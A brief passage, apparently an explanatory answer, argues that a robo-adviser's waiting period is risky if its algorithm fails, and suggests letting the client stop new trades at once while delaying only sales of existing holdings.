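A waiting period would be dangerous if the algorithm had broken down, because the client could lose more money each day. The robo-adviser could let her stop all new trades immediately and apply the wait only to selling what she already owns.
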